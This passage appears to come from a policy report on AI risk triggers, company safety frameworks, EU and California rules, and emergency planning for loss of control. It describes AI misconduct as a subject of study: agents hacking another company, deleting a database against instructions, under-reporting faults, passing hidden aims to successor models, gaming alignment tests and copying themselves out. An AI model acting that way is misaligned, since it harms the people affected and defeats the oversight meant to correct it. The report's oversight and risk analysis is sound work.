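The lead time has to include every delay. If the developer tests its models every two months and needs another two months to confirm a result and approve the spending, the total lead time is 12 months. The ability could double three times in that time, so the trigger falls to 20 hours, an eighth of the dangerous level.

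If progress speeds up, the trigger can come too late. If the doubling time fell to two months, a developer with a 20-hour trigger would reach the dangerous level after six months, with the safeguard half finished. At that pace, the trigger would have to be 2.5 hours, which the best models have already passed. The developer would then need to start building at once and be ready to pause if it reached the dangerous level first. A developer that credibly promises to pause can set a later trigger, because it can finish the safeguard during the pause.

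This arithmetic works for quantities such as task length, where halving is meaningful, but not for most benchmark scores. A model that solves a quarter of the tasks may be two doublings or one new training method away from solving all of them.

### Scheduling a series of actions

Water planners have a method for arranging many such choices, called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. The Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described it in 2013, using the Rhine delta as their example. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goals, called its adaptation tipping point. Then they draw a map, similar to a subway map, showing which measures could take over at each point and which options would no longer be available by then.

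Suppose a dike protects a town until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. A storm barrier could replace it, but would take 20 years to plan and build. If the sea might rise by a centimetre a year, the town has to decide on the barrier when the rise reaches 30 centimetres. The planners can set this threshold without knowing whether the sea will reach it in 2050 or 2080. They also need to watch for decisions that rule out later options. For example, if the town allows houses on the land behind the dike, it can no longer move the dike inland.

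An AI developer could draw a similar map. It might start with behavioural tests, which stop being adequate once models can usually tell when they are being tested. It could then switch to inspecting models' internal workings, if the tools are ready, or to having people grade all the successors' work, if it still employs enough graders. A developer that dismisses its human graders to save money closes a route it may need later. Developers can halt training on any route, but halting becomes more expensive as more customers depend on the models.

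The main difference is that an AI developer's tests are less reliable than the tide gauges that measure sea level. Sea level also changes slowly, whereas a developer may have only months between a trigger and its tipping point.

### What the companies have committed to

In a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky called promises of this kind "if-then commitments". The developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delaying the model if those safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky hoped that people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous could still agree on what to do if it does. Someone who expects the ability never to appear gives up little by agreeing.

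Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework with thresholds for dangerous abilities. The table shows their thresholds for automated AI research. OpenAI's are from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

| Company | Threshold | Planned response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A model could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or AI helps double the pace of progress | Record critical development work, look for threats from people and AI inside the company, and report on progress |
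| OpenAI, "High" | The effect is like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI substantially speeds up AI development, or can do all the work of a research team | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale use inside the company |

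These thresholds are all defined by an ability or a pace, and none is derived from a step-by-step scenario. Two developers could both double their pace but face very different risks because one has people grade its successor models and the other has a model do it. A threshold based on the automated-research scenario would include how much influence a model has over its successors and how often testers find planted aims.

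The companies' thresholds for weapons come closer to concrete scenarios. They typically at least outline who would get help, what the help would let them do, and what harm could follow. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also goes further than the company's threshold. In its section on misalignment, it describes specific pathways to harm and argues in eight claims that the risk is low.

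Anthropic's threshold for the pace of research may also come late. Under the policy, the pace has doubled when a year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers have to work to reach that pace. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If better methods normally provide between half and two-thirds of it, and computing power grows as before, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Improving methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a range of 2 to 3 for methods, which gives a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. She raises this to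 perhaps 10 because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Her estimate is rough, but it suggests that a developer could get an earlier warning by measuring researchers' speed. For instance, a trigger set at a threefold speed-up in labour would go off well before overall progress had doubled.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI in December 2025, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

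| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk identification, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The low scores for identifying and modelling risks help explain why companies define their thresholds by ability. A company that hasn't worked out how an ability leads to harm can't say what level of that ability is too high. Stelling and colleagues want companies to pair each ability threshold with a safeguard threshold, and to use a risk model to explain why those safeguards would be enough. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

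They also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major actions like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision. Of the six parts, most frameworks include some threshold, but they make the action optional and leave out the decider.

These scores call for caution because SaferAI's staff helped write the standard it used, and because the scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Several frameworks have also changed since they were scored. Still, a company could name a decision-maker or set a deadline without any advance in AI science, and copying competitors would help most with governance.

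Anthropic has shown that it can write a commitment that people can check, with a measurement, a threshold and a date. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for getting past its own safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which judged the result itself, met the goal on 6 October.

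### A threshold that may or may not have been crossed

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) uses the documents for Anthropic's planned share sale to trace how the company applied its threshold for the pace of research in late 2026. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold on its own. The next day it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

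The last two statements are consistent, because the policy covers doublings that Anthropic expects as well as ones it observes. Including expected doublings is a sensible way to allow for lead time, but outsiders can't check those expectations. According to Zinner, the evidence Anthropic kept METR from publishing included forecasts for future models, and the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

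Even the observed acceleration was hard to judge. In August Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calculated from the private version of the report that the factor was 1.97. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking it hadn't done so by then.

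The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to show whether the true figure is below 2. If the measurement had a standard error of 0.3, which is optimistic, an estimate of 1.97 would leave a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. A rule to act at 2 gives no guidance here unless it also specifies who has to prove what. One solution is to require the developer to act unless it is 90% sure that the true figure is below 2. With the same standard error, it would have to act once the estimate reached about 1.6. This would give the developer a reason to measure more accurately, since a smaller error would let the estimate get closer to 2 before it had to act.

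METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), concerns a harder question, whether Anthropic's models are misaligned. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. Like Anthropic, the reviewers concluded as their best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

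METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier report about automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Later tests of the model persuaded METR that the conclusion was right.

The argument that a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm weakens with each more capable model, so the developer needs other evidence ready before the argument fails. Anthropic may also have trouble noticing when that happens. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that models now do too well on the company's best tests of research tasks for the results to be informative. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing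 independently, argues more generally that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. Cotra says that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

A trigger worded as "halt if testing shows that the model is misaligned" would therefore probably never go off, whether or not the model is safe. A trigger that requires a halt unless the developer can rule out misalignment would have gone off already, if METR's reviewers are right. For steps that nobody can measure, the developer has to decide in advance whether to risk missing a misaligned model or halting a safe one. The cost calculation favours the stricter rule when the possible harm is very large, and the looser one when the model is too weak to do much damage.

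Anthropic also hadn't finished working out what follows from meeting its own threshold. In the November filing it said it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further, and Zinner found no separate public announcement of the decision. The policy lists some plans, such as recording critical development work. But a company is supposed to settle the consequences of a trigger before it is met, while nobody yet knows whom they will hurt.

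### Whether triggers should bind

Sarma and colleagues argue against "trip wires" that would automatically trigger a response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached near-perfect scores on tests meant to last for years, and policy didn't change much as a result. They conclude that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully predict.

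The argument about past thresholds is the weakest of the three. Nobody had promised to do anything when AI passed a bar exam, so the lack of response is little evidence of what happens when someone has made such a promise. The trouble over Anthropic's threshold supports the other two points. Sarma and colleagues still recommend concrete triggers for reassessing plans. One of their examples is AI automating more than half of AI research, which is also the first step of the automated-research scenario.

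OpenAI did act when a model crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026 it said it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the model had crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. But the threshold came too late to prevent all harm, because in July an OpenAI agent under testing had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The following week's issue of *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Supporters of binding triggers can cite the pause, while those who favour judgement can cite the later slowdown, which followed an incident.

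Anthropic moved away from binding triggers in February 2026, when it dropped its policy's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also argues against pausing AI development because he thinks a pause is infeasible, would risk letting authoritarian states build advanced AI first, and would delay great benefits.

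Competition can change the result of the earlier calculation. If there is a 50% chance that a rival with the same flaw would cause the same harm anyway, a halt by one developer would prevent only half as much harm on average, and the threshold for halting would rise from 37.5% to 75%. Two shared habits, which raise the probability to 64%, would then no longer justify halting alone. If both companies halted, the threshold for each would return to 37.5%. This is a reason to prefer rules that cover every developer.

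Critics reply that the same reasoning lets every developer carry on while waiting for the others. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed the dropped commitment among nine complaints about Anthropic. He also objected that the company's separate framework for complying with the law has no binding provisions on models it uses internally. This gap matters in the automated-research scenario because everything before the final step happens inside the developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that Anthropic presents automating its own research as the core of its business plan and tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. To stop, the people making the decision would therefore have to give up what they had promised shareholders.

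There is also some tension in Amodei's position. He argues that when a leading company adopts a responsible practice, rivals feel pressure from recruits and customers to copy it. If this pressure can spread safety testing, it might also spread binding triggers, and then a company that halted alone would achieve more than the calculation suggests. But rivals may be much slower to copy a pause, because it would hurt them far more than adding a new test.

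Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". This commitment may well be sincere, but it includes no measurement, threshold or deadline, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it had reached that point. It also leaves the decision to people with strong incentives to believe they can build AI safely.

A company could keep some flexibility without going that far. It could bind itself to minor actions, such as having people check the grades after one shared habit appears, since false alarms would do little harm. For more disruptive actions, the trigger could set a default that the board can override if it publishes its reasons within a week. Managers could still respond to circumstances nobody had predicted, but they could no longer carry on by failing to decide. The company should also have to announce changes to a threshold well before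 they take effect, because it isn't really bound by a threshold it can change as it gets close. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research between its two risk reports in 2026, though it disclosed the change.

A long halt is the most expensive action and probably needs an agreement among developers or a law. Amodei now proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic also plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

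## Using scenarios in regulation and emergency planning

The European Union expects developers of the most advanced AI models to write risk scenarios, and California can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. Neither government gives developers a common scenario to analyse. Their rules also depend on governments knowing how to respond to warnings.

### Europe's Code of Practice

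The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risk" from their most capable general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. One way to comply is to follow the *Code of Practice* (2025). Nine independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, led the drafting of its safety chapter.

Companies that sign it must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, a company commits to:

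1. Write "appropriate" scenarios, in an appropriate number and level of detail.
2. Model how the risk could arise, building on those scenarios.
3. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
4. Compare the result with criteria it has set in advance, leaving a safety margin.
5. Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

The estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", so a company could argue that this and two short scenarios are enough. For these four risks, the criteria must include tiers based on what a model can do, much like the companies' existing thresholds.

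The most useful provision covers the report that a company gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the company's safety argument would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, the company must update the report. The conditions are therefore signposts tied to a required action, although that action is a new assessment and not a halt. The report must also describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. In the automated-research scenario, the AI Office should learn from this description that the first model grades its successors, provided the developer sells the first model in Europe.

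Companies also have to report serious incidents.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |

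The two days begin when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Investigators might need months to trace a blackout to unreported faults, so this could happen long after the power failed.

The rules have applied since 2 August 2025. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives a timetable under which the AI Office could enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it have to show in some other way that they comply with the rules. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

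### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

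- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The blackout in the automated-research scenario could be large enough for the definition, but lawyers could argue over whether under-reporting faults counts as evading control. Harms that build up through many small events, as in Bales's polycrisis, fall outside the definition.

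SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds and assesses catastrophic risk, and to follow that framework. It doesn't require scenarios. The law makes a company's own triggers legally binding, but only weakly, because the fine is at most $1 million per violation. In the earlier example a halt would cost $600 million, so a developer that cared only about money would pay the fine. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

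The law covers models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risk from this internal use. The public can't see these summaries.

Under California's AI safety law, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only if someone is hurt or the damage is catastrophic. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This definition soon proved too narrow. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't cover the OpenAI hack, and that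 Scott Wiener, who introduced it, considered the omission a mistake. Under the EU Code, a signatory would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not it hurt anyone.

Governor Gavin Newsom responded in September by ordering new safety rules that revive parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps on mandatory standards and oversight. New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

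### Telling a real analysis from a paper exercise

Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits they set beforehand. A regulator would still have to judge whether the developer had used its scenarios for anything. The following questions would help. The answers are invented for the automated-research scenario.

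| Question | Weak answer | Better answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did you change because of this scenario? | "It informed our overall approach" | "People now check a sample of the model's grades" |
| Which step has the least evidence? | "Experts reviewed every step" | "Inheritance, because nobody has tested whether aims pass through grading" |
| What could make several safeguards fail together? | "We have three layers of protection" | "A release deadline could cut short both testing and inspection" |
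| What finding would make you withdraw your conclusion? | "We monitor new research" | "Testers missing more than 30% of planted aims" |
| Who disagreed with the estimate? | "The team reached a consensus" | "One reviewer put the risk four times higher, and her reasons are attached" |
| Which scenarios did you leave out? | "We covered all relevant risks" | "Theft of the model, which our security team analyses separately" |

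A company could prepare good answers to a published list of questions, so the regulator should check the answers against dated records. The regulator can also change one assumption and ask for a new result within a few days. For example, if testers miss 90% of hidden aims instead of 50%, the total in the earlier calculation rises from 0.48% to 0.86%. A company that uses its risk model should be able to work this out quickly and say which safeguards it would add. An AI system could write a convincing reply in minutes, so the regulator should ask some of its questions in person, to the managers who would have to make the decision.

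Requiring a minimum number of scenarios would be less useful, since it is easy to produce twenty that differ only in their details.

### Choosing scenarios for variety

An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading a virus, as they did with COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) takes this as a warning against preparing for whichever scenario seems most likely. It adds that Britain's security risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those it considers less likely than once in 100,000 years. Either rule could exclude an unprecedented AI disaster.

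They propose asking which government capabilities would help in many kinds of crisis. Armed forces and emergency services already plan this way. The method has three steps.

The first step is to collect scenarios that differ as much as possible. The researchers chose four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class they picked three yes-or-no questions, which give eight combinations of answers to fill with scenarios. For loss of control, the questions were whether access to the AI is concentrated, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has been improving itself. If several scenarios fitted one combination, they preferred the most severe. The library has 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both figures).

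The second step is to rate each capability against each scenario. A capability pairs an action with a target. For example, "contain" paired with "deployment" means that a government can cut off a model that companies are using. The ratings below are invented and assume that officials discover the under-reported faults before the blackout.

| Criterion | Question | Rating for cutting off the model |
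| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes |
| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | No, because nobody has the legal power |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes |
| Effectiveness (1–3) | How much would it change the outcome? | 3 |
| Side effects (1–3) | How much harm would using it cause? | 2, because networks rely on the model |

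Raters consider the earliest moment when a well-meaning government would know about the problem and agree to act. If that moment came only after the blackout, the effectiveness rating would be much lower.

The third step is to choose a rule and count the scenarios in which each capability satisfies it. Under a "no-regret" rule, a capability must be applicable, at least partly effective and not severely harmful. Under a "decisive-only" rule, it must have the top effectiveness rating. A government worried mainly about extinction can count only the worst scenarios.

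The pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities, and these were its main results:

- Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every rule.
- Under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios. Cutting off deployment came first, with 32%.
- The gap between what the scenarios demanded and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks.
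- Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitutes.

If 12 necessary capabilities each had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only 28% of the time. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of them "may effectively hold nothing". That is probably too strong, since a response missing one capability can still limit the damage, but it is a good reason to rehearse the capabilities together.

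These numbers are weak evidence because the research team did the rating itself, with at most two ratings for each capability. The agreement between rules is also weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the five require an effectiveness of at least 2. The stricter decisive-only rule produced a different order. A complete matrix of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios would have 1,820 cells and require up to 9,100 ratings from each rater.

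The choice of scenarios can also decide the result. Twelve of the fifteen scenarios that American emergency planners adopted in the mid-2000s involved terrorism, which skewed the planners' list of capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues state their dimensions in advance, so critics can at least see what they left out. Giving every scenario equal weight avoids forecasting, but adding five similar cyber scenarios would then make cyber capabilities look more valuable.

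The two cheapest recommendations don't depend on the exact scores. A government could name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check which AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators it could call on. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, governments built such networks only after the crisis had begun.

### Degrees of loss of control

Before a lead institution can act, officials have to agree on what counts as loss of control. The EU Code uses the phrase for risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this covers a coding agent that deletes a database against instructions, which has already happened. The International AI Safety Report's definition excludes that incident because it applies only when there is "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues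 (2025), at the evaluation group Apollo Research, worry that loose definitions will lead to false alarms and make people dismiss the danger.

A review of 130 works found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 gave enough detail to estimate the economic cost. The review plotted these 12 by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), then used the graph to help define three degrees of loss of control.

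| Degree | Meaning | Scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deviation | Some harm, which is fairly easy to contain | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, which is difficult but possible to contain | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction | 4 |

The line between the first two degrees is about $1.4 billion. A 2011 American assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. A blackout costing $1.2 billion would therefore exceed California's damage threshold but count only as a deviation.

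The graph plots severity and persistence on logarithmic scales from 0 to 100, where 100 stands for $550 trillion. The $1.4 billion line falls at 62, and the $10 billion average harm from the automated-research scenario would fall at 68.

However, both axes of the graph use the same cost estimate, so it ranks scenarios by cost alone. An AI system that does $50 billion of damage in an hour would appear at the same point as one that does the same damage over five years while resisting removal. Emergency planners need to tell these cases apart, because a shutdown team would arrive too late in the first but could prevent most of the harm in the second.

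Their practical advice doesn't depend on the graph. Researchers disagree about which abilities would let an AI system escape control, so Stix and colleagues concentrate on three things people can already limit. Here is how an electricity network company might apply them:

- **Deployment context** is where and for what purpose people use the system. An electricity network is critical infrastructure, so the company should check whether one failure could spread to other systems, and consider not using AI there at all.
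- **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities the system has to affect the world. It may need sensor data and a way to schedule repairs, but it shouldn't be the only source of fault reports.
- **Permissions** are what it may do with those opportunities. It might be allowed to suggest closing a fault report but not to close one without an engineer's approval.

These limits could prevent the blackout even if nobody discovered the unintended aim. They are harder to apply inside the developer, where research agents are useful largely because they can do so much without approval. Stix and colleagues also expect economic pressure to give AI systems more access over time.

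They argue that society will very probably face a loss-of-control threat eventually, because malfunctions could cause one even if researchers solved alignment. This argument is convincing only if the yearly risk doesn't keep falling. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk would never exceed 2%.

### Planning for the emergency itself

RAND has published a report on emergency preparedness for loss of control and, in October 2025, an outline for a response plan. The preparedness report, which Stix and colleagues quote, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. That definition describes the emergency reasonably well, but officials couldn't use it to decide when to activate a plan. In the first hours, they probably wouldn't know whether they faced a rogue system,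 a hacker or a software fault. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency games had the same problem.

A plan should therefore start from things people can observe. Suppose inspectors find the same AI system under-reporting faults at three electricity companies on one day. The plan could put a response team on alert immediately, whatever the cause, and save more disruptive steps for later evidence. It would also need answers to these questions:

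- Who decides that this is an emergency?
- Who can order the companies to disconnect the system, and under what law?
- How will the companies run their networks without it, and for how long?
- Who can make the developer stop training successors and preserve its records?
- Who warns other countries whose networks use the same system?

Mengesha and colleagues apply a similar test to a scenario in which a model copies itself to rented computers. They ask who would detect the copying, which agency would be responsible, and what powers that agency would need over computing providers. They also point out that RAND's response plan covers only loss of control. A government that wrote a separate plan for every type of AI crisis might assign the same few experts to all of them.

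Governments can plan for a scenario without agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan while disagreeing about its likelihood. Probability matters more when governments decide how much to spend. Listing phone numbers and checking legal powers is cheap enough to justify even if the scenario is unlikely, but keeping a complete manual backup for every electricity network may not be.

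### Matching government triggers to the evidence

A company's triggers mostly apply to its own models, whereas a government has to make decisions about security, jobs and research that depend on different evidence. Sarma and colleagues tie the timing of each decision to the evidence most relevant to it.

| Decision | Evidence | Example (details invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety and security measures | Demonstrated capabilities, and whether they change the existing risk | A model finds flaws in network software faster than companies can repair them |
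| Help for workers | Observed effects on jobs and productivity | Employment in an occupation falls by 10% in a year |
| Investment in innovation | No trigger, because it should continue whatever people believe about timelines | The research budget stays in place |

Security measures need to be in place before anyone observes harm, because nobody can recall a stolen model. But capability tests are a poor guide to unemployment, since companies may take years to reorganise around a new system or may hire more people to use it. A government that paid for retraining whenever a benchmark score rose could train people for jobs that later disappear, or retrain workers whose jobs weren't at risk.

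But waiting for effects on the labour market would delay help for workers. If employment figures arrive three months late and a retraining programme takes 18 months to set up, workers will wait 21 months. The government could instead design the programme and pass the necessary law once there is evidence that AI systems can do the work, then release the money when jobs start to disappear. Security measures may need similar preparation, because the first proof that a new capability has shifted the balance between attackers and defenders may be an attack.

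Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts to show how a decision would change the outcome. A minister who knows only that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% still doesn't know whether to act. Estimates of 20% without independent grading of successor models and 12% with it would be much more useful, even if both were rough.

### What bank stress tests suggest

Regulators could also give every developer the same scenario. In early 2009 the Federal Reserve and other American regulators gave the country's 19 largest bank holding companies a hypothetical recession in which unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010. The banks estimated their losses, and supervisors challenged the estimates. In May the regulators published the results for each bank, and ten banks had to raise a total of about $75 billion. Unemployment actually averaged 9.6% in 2010, so the scenario was severe but plausible.

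An AI regulator could copy the common scenario, the challenge from supervisors and the requirement to fix what the test finds. It might ask all large developers to suppose that a model which graded its last two successors has a hidden aim, and to show how quickly they could stop training, trace the model's influence and replace the successors. As with the Treasury's terrorism data call, the developers wouldn't have to agree on how likely the scenario was.

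An important difference is that a bank that failed the test could raise more capital to absorb future losses, but a developer can't hold a reserve that absorbs a loss of control. Money could compensate some victims, but it couldn't restore control. The regulator would instead have to measure things like the number of hours it takes to halt training. Banks had records of losses in earlier recessions, while the regulator has much less evidence about how many hours would be safe.

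Publishing results is also riskier with AI than with banks. Each bank's published results helped to calm investors, but a detailed account of how a developer would miss a model's hidden aim could help attackers. A published scenario might also end up in a model's training data, and the model might then behave well in that situation but badly in others. Regulators could publish the general scenario and each company's overall result but keep the technical details confidential.

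Companies may also prepare only for the published scenario. For years the Federal Reserve kept details of its stress-test models secret, partly to stop banks from arranging their investments to suit the models, though in October 2025 it proposed publishing more. The main scenarios in its 2022 and 2023 tests assumed low or falling interest rates. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed after rising rates had cut the value of its bonds. The bank wasn't yet subject to the annual test, but passing it would have revealed little about whether the bank could withstand rising rates.

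An AI regulator could publish one scenario a year, so that outsiders can compare developers' answers, and give developers a second one without notice. It would need staff who understand the technology well enough to write the surprise scenario and judge the responses. When the EU Code came out, its chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and add a foresight unit, because nobody there had the job of studying developments at the frontier of AI.
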